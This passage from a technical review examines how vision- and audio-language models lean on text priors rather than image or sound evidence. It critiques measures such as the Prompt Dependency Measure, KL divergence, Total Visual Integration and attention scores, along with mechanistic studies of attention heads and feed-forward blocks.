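Level 1 of DEAF is the most directly relevant to learned expectations. No text describes the voice, so a model that reports a cheerful tone must have inferred it from the meaning of the words. The same kind of association could lead a model to report a sob that isn't in the recording. But DEAF scores only the emotion, not the vocal details a model cites for it.

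One published answer from level 3 does contain such details. The voice was happy, but the false text pointed to anger. GPT-4o-Audio answered that the speaker was angry and added, "The intensity and sharpness in their voice likely reflect those feelings." The anger came from the text, but the model probably invented the sharpness based on what it had learned about angry voices. However, a happy voice can also be intense, and a single answer doesn't show how often this happens.

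To test whether the words affect how a model describes a voice, researchers could record one sad sentence and one neutral sentence in the same calm voice and ask the model to describe the voice in each. If it reported sobbing only for the sad sentence, the words would be the cause of the error. The researchers would then need to check that the model can tell a calm voice from a sobbing one when the words are neutral.

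### Is sound worse off than vision?

Xiong and colleagues suggest that text dominance is more severe in audio than in vision. They contrast vision models' 40 to 60% accuracy on *V-FAT* with robustness scores below 15% in DEAF. However, these are different measures, and the robustness formula gives low scores even to models that process audio well.

Comparing accuracy for the same model is fairer. Gemini 3 Flash answered 77.5% of *V-FAT*'s open questions correctly when given an unusual picture and a false prompt. At DEAF's level 3, its accuracy was 0.0% for emotions, 1.0% for background sounds and 23.7% for speakers. The difference is large, but the tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. People can easily see that a statue is holding a sword, but they recognised the emotion in DEAF's clips only about half the time.

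Tests of the same model on both sights and sounds give mixed results. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse on sounds than on sights in CMM, but Qwen2.5-Omni accepted invented sounds and invented visual cues about equally often in EmoReAlM. Results also depend on the type of sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the recording in 83% of ALME's conflicts, where the evidence was a spoken word. Models do much worse with tone of voice and background noise, which they also recognize least accurately.

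## Measuring reliance on text from probabilities and attention

The mirage score and the Text Dominance Ratio count final answers, which can hide much of an image's effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a woman in a picture is crying, and still answers "yes" without the picture. The picture may have had no effect, or it may have lowered the probability of "yes" from 95% to 55%. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the picture. With open models, they can also compare attention weights and hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the network computes for each token.

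### How much the picture changes the next word

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, introduced the Prompt Dependency Measure (PDM). At each step of an answer, they run the model once with the image and once without it, keeping the prompt and the words written so far the same. They then measure how far apart the two sets of next-word probabilities are. Their main version uses the Hellinger distance:

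H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √[ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ]

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of word i with and without the image. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no word has a nonzero probability in both.

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 with the image and 0.6 without it. The square roots differ by 0.062 for "yes" and by 0.085 for "no", so the distance is √[(0.0039 + 0.0072)/2], or about 0.07. If the model instead gave "yes" a probability of 0.1 without the image, the distance would be about 0.46.

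The model would probably answer "yes" in both cases. In the first, the text alone nearly produces that answer, but in the second the text favors "no" and the image reverses it. A low PDM therefore means the model would have made almost the same prediction without the image.

Favero and colleagues warn that a low value doesn't necessarily indicate a hallucination. A model may predict a word correctly without the image. After "peanut", for example, it needs no picture to predict "butter". Words such as "the" and "of" also have low values.

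### The decline over a long description

When an early version of LLaVA (2023) described everyday photographs, the PDM fell as the text grew longer. Favero and colleagues estimated a decay rate of 0.016 per token, so the PDM halved about every 43 tokens. Invented objects were rare near the beginning and became more common as the PDM fell.

A second version of the measure takes the model's most likely next word with the image and finds where that word ranks in the run without the image. A rank of 1 means that both runs favour the same word. The average rank approached 1 after about 30 tokens, so the model then mostly wrote what it would have written without the image.

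Favero and colleagues describe this as a fading memory of the image. They attribute invented objects to excessive reliance on the language prior rather than poor vision, partly because subtracting the text-only scores reduced the errors.

The decline alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the run without the image still includes the words the model wrote while it had the image. One of Favero and colleagues' examples describes a man, "likely a chef", standing in a kitchen. Once the text mentions a chef, "kitchen" is easy to guess without the image. The PDM would therefore fall even for a model that used the picture perfectly. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is harmless if the text already contains the relevant information.

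The link with invented objects is also weaker than it looks, because both curves change with position in the text and models tend to describe the most obvious things first. A better test would compare real and invented objects mentioned at the same point in a description.

### LLaVA's errors on POPE

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, compared correct and incorrect answers directly. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) yes/no questions from POPE about whether an object was in a photograph, then repeated the questions without the photographs. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

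KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The order of the two distributions matters, because the formula weights each word by its probability in the first one. In the example where the image raises "yes" from 0.1 to 0.7, the divergence is 1.03 with the image's probabilities first and 0.79 with the text-only probabilities first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

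| Divergence | Correct answers | Answers counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| KL(with image‖text only) | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| KL(text only‖with image) | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.28 | 0.11 |

By all three measures, the image changed the probabilities less when LLaVA was wrong. Ren and colleagues conclude that language priors dominate when a model hallucinates. Their decoding method subtracts more of the text-only scores when the two distributions are close.

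Weak evidence could produce the same pattern. Suppose the text alone gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. If a clear picture raises the probability of the correct answer to 95%, the KL divergence of the with-image probabilities from the text-only ones is 0.49. If an unclear picture raises the wrong answer to 55%, the divergence is only 0.005. In the second case, the model is wrong because the picture provides little evidence, not because a text prior overrides it.

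Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, on the questions LLaVA had answered incorrectly. They compared CLIP's vector for the photograph with its vector for "A photo of a [object]" and used the similarity to decide whether the object was present. CLIP was right 83.0% of the time, which they take as evidence that the encoder had the necessary information.

The other reported figures weaken this argument. CLIP's precision (the share of its "present" decisions that were correct) was 83.7%, and its recall (the share of present objects it detected) was 98.3%. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 82% of the questions concerned objects that were in the photograph, so always deciding "present" would have been right about as often. When the object was absent, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time.

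So most of LLaVA's "hallucinations" in this test were objects it had missed, not objects it had invented. If the divergence table uses the same answers, it mainly shows that the image had little effect when LLaVA overlooked something. The test also used POPE's random version, whose absent objects have no particular connection to the scene, so it provides little evidence about details that a model invents because they fit the scene.

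### Where hidden states begin to differ

A model can give similar answers with and without an image even if it processes the two inputs differently. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* therefore compares the last token's hidden states with and without the image at each layer. It measures the distance between them as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the distance is zero when they point in the same direction.

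The researchers first divided each benchmark into questions for which removing the image changed the model's answer and questions for which it didn't. In the early layers, the average distance was similar for both groups. From a certain layer onward, it was clearly larger for the questions whose answers changed. They call this layer the Visual Integration Point, written l\*. Total Visual Integration (TVI) is the average distance from that layer to the last layer, L:

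TVI = [1/(L − l\* + 1)] · Σ d(zₗ with image, zₗ without image), for l from l\* to L

Here zₗ is the hidden state at layer l and d is the distance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) has 28 layers, and the researchers set its integration point at layer 18, so its TVI is the average of 11 distances. A low TVI is meant to indicate a strong language prior.

They found such a point in all 60 combinations of 10 models and six benchmarks, though the paper's conclusion still gives nine models. Its position varied by model. It was layer 9 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and a little over halfway through the layers in three sizes of Gemma 3 (2025). The researchers chose the layers by eye, but an automatic rule gave nearly the same results, so the exact choice seems to matter little.

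It is not very surprising that this point exists, because the last hidden state determines the next word. If removing the image changes the answer, the hidden states must differ by the end. The researchers also tried a grouping that doesn't depend on the model's answers. They paired general-knowledge questions with unrelated photographs and compared them with ordinary questions about pictures. TVI was lower for the unrelated photographs, as expected, although the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

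They then tested whether TVI was higher when models answered correctly. The table shows rank correlations on the two conflict tests, VLind-Bench and ViLP, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: VLind-Bench / ViLP | InternVL3-8B (2025): VLind-Bench / ViLP |
|---|---|---|
| Total Visual Integration | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.57 |
| Difference between final outputs | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.56 |
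| Attention to the image | 0.09 / −0.04 | 0.50 / 0.07 |

TVI had the highest correlation each time, though it only slightly beat the output measure for InternVL3 on ViLP. Part of the correlation comes from the choice of tests. In a conflict test, a model usually has to change its text-only answer to be right. For VLind-Bench, the researchers also rewrote every question so that the correct answer was "yes". Any measure of change would do well under these conditions, whatever caused the change. But the output measure has the same advantage, so TVI's much better result on VLind-Bench suggests that the hidden states contain additional information.

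In another test, increasing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image raised its TVI from 0.038 to 0.144, but its accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.3%. An image can evidently change a model's internal state a great deal without helping it answer many more questions correctly. The researchers also note that TVI can be high for difficult pictures even when the answer is wrong.

### Correcting a caption's score for common wording

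VisualGPTScore, from the study by Lin and colleagues, measures how well a caption fits a picture. The score is the probability that a model would write the caption t given the image i, averaged over the caption's words so that long captions aren't at a disadvantage. To correct for common wording, they divide it by the caption's text-only probability:

corrected score = P(t|i) / P(t)^α

The exponent α sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). One to three pictures of random noise are enough to estimate P(t).

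Suppose a model gives "She wipes away tears" a score of 0.02 with a photograph and 0.01 with noise, and gives "Her cheeks are dry" 0.01 with the photograph and 0.001 with noise. Without the correction, the first sentence scores twice as high as the second. With α = 1, the scores become 2 and 10, so the second sentence ranks higher, because the photograph made it ten times as likely as noise did and made the first only twice as likely.

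How much correction helps depends on the alternative captions. The next table gives results for BLIP (2022), in percent. The wrong captions are scrambled sentences in ARO-Flickr and sensible sentences with a word replaced in SugarCrepe. In Winoground, a model must match two similar captions to two pictures and gets credit only if it matches both correctly.

| Test | Noise instead of the picture | α = 0 | α = 1 | Best α |
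|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO-Flickr | 99.1 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced words | 75.9 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
| Winoground | not given | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |

On ARO-Flickr, the text term alone identifies almost every correct caption, so dividing it out greatly lowers the score. On Winoground, a model gets no points for preferring the more common caption for both pictures, and dividing out the text term helps. Doing so also raised the newer LLaVA-1.5's Winoground score from 36.3 to 44.3.

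Lin and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The model's original score is right if captions are as common in the test as in the training data, and the full correction is right if all captions are equally likely in the test. The best α therefore depends on both the model's behavior and how the test differs from the training data, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that the model relied too much on text.

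### Attention to the model's own words

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, look at what a model attends to when it names an object. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. The Prelim Attention Score adds up the weights on the words the model has already written and averages the total over the heads:

PAS = (1/n) · Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j)

Here n is the number of heads, k is the object word, j runs over the words the model wrote before k, and Aₕ(k, j) is head h's weight on word j. The weights on the image, the prompt, the model's own words and a start marker add up to 1, so more attention to one leaves less for the others. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues use the network's first layer because it usually gave the best results.

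They tested the score on descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, all 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. On average, a randomly picked invented object scored higher than a randomly picked real one 85.0% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A similar score based on attention to the image reached 80.3%.

They also tried three measures that, like the PDM, compare probabilities with and without the image. These averaged 74.5%, 80.2% and 82.2%. They estimated the text-only probabilities by averaging the model's predictions over other photographs, one for each kind of object. This required up to 80 extra runs, whereas PAS requires none.

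An object's position in the description may account for much of PAS's success. As a description grows, the model has more of its own words to attend to, and Lu and colleagues found that invented objects tend to come late. If LLaVA spread its attention evenly over 576 image tokens, 20 prompt tokens and its own words, those words would receive 3% of the attention after 20 tokens and 14% after 100. PAS would then flag objects mentioned late, even though the model's use of the image had not changed.

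The results for LLaVA fit this explanation. In the first layer, attention to the model's own words separated real from invented objects with a score of 84.2%. Attention to the image, the prompt and the start marker scored 84.1%, 83.9% and 83.1%, and for these three, low attention indicated an invented object. If the amount of text so far drives all four measures, they should perform about equally.

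Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models switch to a less reliable mode in which they depend on their own words, possibly because the model perceives images poorly or the image is hard to interpret. PAS may therefore be a useful warning even though it doesn't show that text overrode good evidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory's news release *Seeing or guessing?* (2026) suggests that the method could eventually support checks in medical imaging, but the published tests used everyday photographs.

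Other researchers doubt that attention weights can separate real from invented objects. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that during the stage in which LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the image, the amount of attention was almost the same for both. *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that attention weights are unreliable because they don't show how strongly a token affects the output. It adds gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a token's contribution changed slightly.

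The TVI study also found that when the language prior was strong, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's total attention to the image was sometimes high but concentrated on a small, irrelevant part of it.

### When text and picture agree

A low distance is ambiguous in the same way as an unchanged answer in a blind run, because the picture may confirm what the text suggests. Suppose the picture shows a woman crying, and the model gives "tears" a probability of 0.90 without the picture and 0.95 with it. The Hellinger distance is about 0.07, the same as in the first yes/no example, although the model may have detected the tears in the picture.

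On MME, an ordinary benchmark of yes/no questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer with and without the picture 77% of the time. In many of these cases, the text-only answer may have been right.

A high distance doesn't show that the model used the image correctly, either, because the PDM measures how much the image changes the model's probabilities, not whether the change makes the answer more accurate. If a model mistakes a glint of light for a tear, the image might raise the probability of "tears" from 0.1 to 0.7. The distance would be 0.46, even though the image shows no tears.

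### What counts as no picture

The distance also depends on what replaces the picture. Favero and colleagues and Ren and colleagues omit the picture, Lin and colleagues use random noise, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues average over other photographs. These methods can give different estimates of the same language prior.

Leaving the picture out can create a large distance by itself. Suppose a model always begins its description with "She" when it has the picture. Without the picture, it begins with "She" 60% of the time and with "I" 40% of the time, as in "I can't see an image". The Hellinger distance is 0.47, as large as when the image reversed a yes/no answer, but it reflects only whether a picture was present.

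This concern is real, because in the TVI study, adding an unrelated photograph changed the hidden states in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B more than adding a relevant one did. Averaging over real photographs avoids the problem of a missing image, but the result then depends on which photographs are used. If many of them showed people crying, the average would overstate how likely "tears" is from text alone.

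### From invented objects to invented tears

None of the five papers that introduced these measures tests them against labelled examples of invented emotional cues, such as tears or sobs. Favero and colleagues compared the PDM with invented objects in photographs, and Ren and colleagues used POPE's questions about objects. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested PAS on 80 kinds of object in one dataset and 20 in another, and left attributes, relationships and question answering to future work. Lin and colleagues tested their correction on choosing captions. The TVI study used accuracy on benchmarks, which included questions about details such as the sword in the Statue of Liberty's hand but none about signs of emotion.

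The results for objects may not carry over to signs of emotion such as tears. After writing "she is sad", a model will assign "tears" a high probability even without the picture. The PDM could then be low whether the tears are real or invented.

EmoReAlM would allow a direct test because it labels which cues are absent. Researchers could take a clip in which a man never claps and ask Qwen2.5-Omni, with and without the clip, whether his clapping suggests happiness. If the clip lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.55, the model would still favor "yes", which would be evidence that the expectation from the text outweighed evidence from the clip that had affected the output. If the probability stayed at 0.8, the cause would remain unclear.

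## Where text gains the upper hand inside the network

Comparing a model's outputs with and without a picture shows how much the picture mattered, but not which parts of the network limited its influence. Total Visual Integration narrows the search to a range of layers. To locate those parts more precisely, researchers examine the two components inside each layer.

The first component, attention, moves information between positions in the input. When a model is about to answer "Is there a dog?", attention can bring information from the image patches and the word "dog" to the position where the answer will appear. The second component, the feed-forward block, transforms the vector at each position separately. Research on text-only models suggests that these blocks store many learned associations, such as the usual colour of a strawberry. Each component adds its output to the vector it received,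 so researchers can estimate what each one contributed.

Researchers either read information out of the network or intervene in it. In probing, they train a simple classifier to read something, such as the colour of a banana, from the network's vectors. With the logit lens, they apply the network's final word-scoring step to an earlier layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Probing and the logit lens show what information can be read out, but not whether the network uses it. In an intervention, researchers change the activity of one part and see how the answer changes. They may disable the part or patch it, which means replacing its output with the output from another run.

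### Feed-forward blocks in LLaVA-1.5

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, used the logit lens on 50 of POPE's hardest yes/no questions, whose absent objects often accompany the objects in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) answered 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly. For each component, they measured

contribution = change in the correct answer's score − change in the wrong answer's score

A positive value means that the component pushed towards the correct answer.

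| Component | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward blocks, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward blocks, layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

On average, attention favoured the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. In those cases, the correct answer had a high probability in the middle layers, which then fell to a low one. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers the visual evidence, and that feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 add language priors that can override it.

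The measurement includes only ten wrong answers and doesn't show that the feed-forward contribution comes from text. In the correct answers, the same blocks pushed towards the right answer much more strongly than attention did. A feed-forward block processes the information attention has brought to its position, so it could amplify a misread shape as easily as an expectation from text. Repeating the measurement without the pictures would help distinguish the two, because an expectation from text should still push in the same direction.

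The totals are also hard to reconcile with a simple division of labour. On questions the model answered correctly, the feed-forward blocks outside layers 16 to 22 must have contributed 1.7 − 8.4 = −6.7, a strong push towards the wrong answer.

To test their explanation, Guo and colleagues damped the blocks by multiplying their output by 1 − α. For POPE, they set α to 0.6 in layer 18, leaving 40% of that block's output. On everyday photographs from MSCOCO, this raised LLaVA's accuracy from 88.5% to 89.2% when the absent objects were random, but only from 85.1% to 85.2% when they suited the scene. On two other sets of photographs, accuracy on objects that suited the scene fell slightly. Questions about these objects should have gained the most if damping had removed expectations about which objects go together.

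For free descriptions, Guo and colleagues damped a later layer more strongly. The share of LLaVA's descriptions with an invented object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the descriptions also mentioned fewer of the real objects. InstructBLIP-7B (2023) improved much more, from 63.4% to 49.2%. Among newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) improved from 57.4% to 55.8%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) stayed at 36.6%, and InternVL3-8B (2025) got worse, from 29.2% to 31.0%. The layer range for the other models was set to the same relative depth as in LLaVA, so the right layers to damp may be at a different depth in those models.

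### Heads that copy the prompt's number

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* traces the copying of false counts, as in the waterlily example, to a few attention heads. The researchers disabled one head at a time by replacing its output with an average, which removes information specific to the input. They ranked the heads by how often this restored the true count, then disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

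| Model | Followed the false number: normal / random heads disabled / top heads disabled | Gave the true number: normal / top heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | 42.6% / 37.8% / 1.4% | 45.7% / 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 56.5% / 54.6% / 3.2% | 37.7% / 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B (2025) | 64.1% / 58.3% / 10.2% | 30.5% / 70.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary counting questions changed by about a point in two models and rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision. The recovered counts support the earlier finding that text in the prompt can override a count the model is able to make.

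The same heads also affected answers about colour. When the prompt named a false colour, such as "Describe the purple banana" for an image of a yellow one, LLaVA-OneVision followed it 99% of the time normally and 5% with the heads disabled. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement came from answers that named no colour, which made up about a sixth of LLaVA-OneVision's answers.

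Seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten heads and five of Qwen2-VL's are in the first layer. Five of the top ten heads are the same in both models, which is unlikely to be chance because each model has hundreds of heads. The two models have different image encoders but share the Qwen2 language model, so the tendency to copy probably comes from the language model rather than from the training that connected it to images.

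When the researchers checked for side effects on POPE, accuracy stayed at 89.3% in LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point in the other two models. So the heads that copy a false number from the prompt seem to contribute little to ordinary errors about absent objects, where the prompt contains no false statement.

### When the picture overrides knowledge

Images can also wrongly override text priors. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. The models correctly gave the usual colour for only 17.7 to 55.7% of these pictures. When the researchers asked about the colour in the picture, or showed a normal strawberry, the models were right 86 to 96% of the time.

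Lietzow and colleagues then kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, with "blue" for the strawberry "here" and "red" for strawberries "usually". They patched the output of single components from one run into the other and calculated

restoration = (patched gap − original gap) / (other run's gap − original gap)

where the gap is the score of "red" minus the score of "blue". Suppose the gap is 4 in the "usually" run and −6 in the "here" run. If patching one head into the "usually" run lowers its gap to 1.5, that head's restoration score is (1.5 − 4)/(−6 − 4), or 0.25.

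Only 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads had a large effect, and most of them were in the second half of the network. Disabling the heads that supported the switch from picture to knowledge changed 68 to 96% of the "usually" answers but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the "here" answers. Disabling the most influential feed-forward blocks changed 11 to 74% of the "usually" answers and at most 1.4% of the "here" answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default, and that to answer from knowledge, they need a few heads to redirect the flow of information and feed-forward blocks to then amplify the stored fact.

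However, the question asked for the stored fact, so these heads were helping the model answer correctly rather than hallucinate. The word "usually" may activate them when a plain question about the picture would not. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the network handles the two questions. When they instead found the heads by varying the picture, disabling those heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture, so the visual default may be less robust than the main result suggests.

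Most of the same attention heads turned up again in a test with stranger scenes, such as a cube-shaped watermelon. So the mechanism is not limited to colour, though that test had only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

### Attention or feed-forward blocks?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. When the prompt contains a false "four", only attention can carry it to the answer position, so attention heads had to be involved. The usual colour of a strawberry isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the network's weights, and feed-forward blocks are a likely place to store it. POPE's questions name an object without stating that it is present, so an expectation about it must also come from the weights.

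The researchers also tested different parts of the network. The counting study did not test feed-forward blocks, and Guo and colleagues did not disable single heads. FADE and the strawberry study roughly agree on depth, because layers 16 to 22 of LLaVA's 32 are in the second half of the network. The copying heads are mostly in earlier layers, perhaps because the number in the prompt is available from the first layer.

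The two studies seem to disagree most about whether models usually follow the picture or their expectations, but they selected different cases. Guo and colleagues looked for errors, while Lietzow and colleagues discarded the pictures whose colour a model misreported. A large blue strawberry is also much stronger evidence than the absence of a small object from a busy kitchen.

### Information that is present but may be unused

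Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested whether a model that calls a blue banana yellow still encodes the blue. They studied ten open models with roughly 7 to 72 billion parameters. Probes could read the pictured colour a tenth of the way through the network, with a score above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did almost equally well whether the model favoured the pictured colour or the object's usual one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode visual evidence well enough but fail to act on it.

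They also measured how far apart a network's vectors were for a blue banana and a yellow one. In eight of the ten models, the average distance differed by less than 10% between cases the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. The exceptions were the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, where the distance in correct cases was 20% larger for the smaller model and 19% smaller for the larger one. These results are good evidence that the colour isn't completely lost. The final gap between the two answers' scores did predict success, but this is less informative because that gap practically determines the answer.

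Their patching experiment replaced the vectors from the blue-banana run with those from a yellow-banana run. This switched 60 to 84% of the answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Nearly all of the effect came from the image positions, so the models evidently used the colour stored there. But after the swap, the visual information and the text both supported "yellow", so the experiment does not show a prior overriding visual evidence. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues strengthened the visual signal instead, results improved by at most 3.8%.

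A probe may also detect a signal that is too weak for the network to use, or that the network normally takes from elsewhere. For example, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that text positions contained enough visual information for a model to recover the correct answer when the researchers corrupted the image, but that the model used them only as a secondary source when the image was intact.

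Finding a clear pattern in the network's vectors doesn't guarantee control over the answer, either. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four models screenshots with outdated text about where something was. The text shifted the models' vectors, and 32 directions, out of a possible 4,096, captured 50 to 64% of that shift on new examples. Directions fitted to deliberately mismatched examples captured only 38 to 51%. Yet using each kind to undo part of the shift corrected almost the same number of errors, 60 and 59 out of 66.

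In *Not Blind but Silenced*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also argue that visual information persists through the layers while language priors suppress it, but they call the analysis behind this idea preliminary.

### Testing each step with questions

Researchers can also ask a model what it recognises, without looking inside the network. In a picture used by Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and text alone suggests "volleyball". Fang and colleagues test four stages:

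1. Is there soccer in the picture? (yes)
2. Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball? (yes to both)
3. Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer? (no to both)
4. Which word completes the sentence?

Fang and colleagues compared two groups of examples in which the model's text-only completion was wrong. In one group, the model kept the wrong word after it received the picture, and in the other, the picture led it to the correct word. On average, the four models did worse on the first group by 9.8 points at stage 1, 10.7 at stage 2 and 33.7 at stage 3. They therefore consider rejecting misleading alternatives a critical stage. However, the correct answer is always yes at the first two stages and no at the third, so a bias toward answering yes could cause much of this pattern. Gemma 3 4B (2025) passed stage 3 only 59.8% of the time even when the picture had corrected its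 completion.

The examples in which a model passed all three stages are more informative. Fang and colleagues measured the strength of the language prior as

prior score = P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct word)]

with both probabilities taken from the run without the picture. Even when this score was at least 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 or more against the correct word, the five models completed 89.9 to 95.6% of the sentences correctly. With weaker priors, accuracy was two to eight points higher. Some of these differences rest on few errors, such as one in 43 examples against ten in 99 for LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B (2025).

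A strong prior occasionally prevailed even after a model had answered every question about the picture correctly. When a model kept the answer suggested by the text despite seeing the picture, it had usually failed stage 3 as well. A false "yes" at that stage could come from poor vision, a bias toward answering "yes", or the same expectation from text.

Small changes in wording, such as replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", sometimes weakened the prior and changed the completion. Fang and colleagues chose these examples to show that this can happen, not to measure how often it does.

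### Text-only answers or a false internal image?

When a model describes an image it was never given, it could be answering directly from the wording of the question. It could also be building something like an internal image, such as a typical X-ray, and answering from that. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that both happen, and that both can also happen when a real image is present.

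An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so Ben-Levi and colleagues compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image (the blind answer). They labelled an answer mirage-like if the blind answer was the same and similarly worded, and non-mirage if the blind answer expressed uncertainty or stated that the image was needed. They excluded cases where the blind answer was confident but different.

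GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times, which sometimes changed the label. This let the researchers train probes on pairs of answers about the same image and nearly the same question. As a check, they also trained a classifier on the words of the answers alone. The next table shows the accuracy of both, where chance is 50%. The last column is for a probe that used the difference between the network's vectors with and without the image.

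| Model and benchmark | Probe | Words only | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B (2025), VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025), VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The ordinary probe beat the word-based classifier every time, but by as little as one point. The difference probe did much better, partly because it had access to the blind run that determined the label. Detecting that the blind answer mentioned a missing image would have nearly revealed the label. The labels are also uncertain, because an unchanged answer is as ambiguous here as in any other blind run.

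The case for two mechanisms depends mainly on VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, where the probes usually worked best. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much a question's wording helps with its answer:

Prior Harnessing Index = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The proposed explanation is that the model may have relied on a false internal image on VQA-RAD, since the wording of the questions did not help.

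GPT-5 mini labeled 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. But it also gave that label to 99% of the VQA-RAD questions with non-mirage answers, so the high VQA-RAD rate reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. The benchmarks also differ in format, which could affect how well probes work.

Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and do not test it causally. A causal test would need to change the suspected internal image and show that this changes the answer.

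### Tone of voice and a written claim

Banerjee and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen2-Audio (2024), which follows false written claims about a speaker especially often. A probe identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from layer 13 of the encoder onwards, and this information still reached the language model. Lost evidence therefore can't explain the model's errors about gender. The main probing result doesn't cover tone of voice, which is harder to recognise.

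Blocking attention from the answer's position to the false claim changed almost nothing, because the words in between already carried information from the claim. So Banerjee and colleagues let the model answer freely and blocked attention from every word it wrote to the claim in layers 10 to 21. The share of answers that repeated the false claim fell from 100% to 38% for emotion and from 100% to 43% for gender. The share that named the emotion in the voice rose from 0% to 50%.

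These figures come from a few dozen recordings at most. Still, 50% is close to the 54% that Qwen2-Audio scored when identifying emotion from the voice alone, although that test used a different answer format. The model apparently had usable evidence about the tone, but the written claim kept it from using that evidence in its answer.

Banerjee and colleagues say the repair works only in free-form answers, though their multiple-choice results are less clear. Blocking the claim from every later position in all layers reduced text dominance for emotion from 98% to 15%, but also cut accuracy in a check of the model's normal ability from 100% to 37%.

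They also tried to strengthen the sound by multiplying the audio signal by five, but this left text dominance unchanged and reduced the model's accuracy in the same kind of check from 100% to 10%. Back-patching, a repair that copies activity from later layers into earlier ones, failed too. They draw no conclusion from this, because it also failed when they tried it on the kind of task for which other researchers had developed it.

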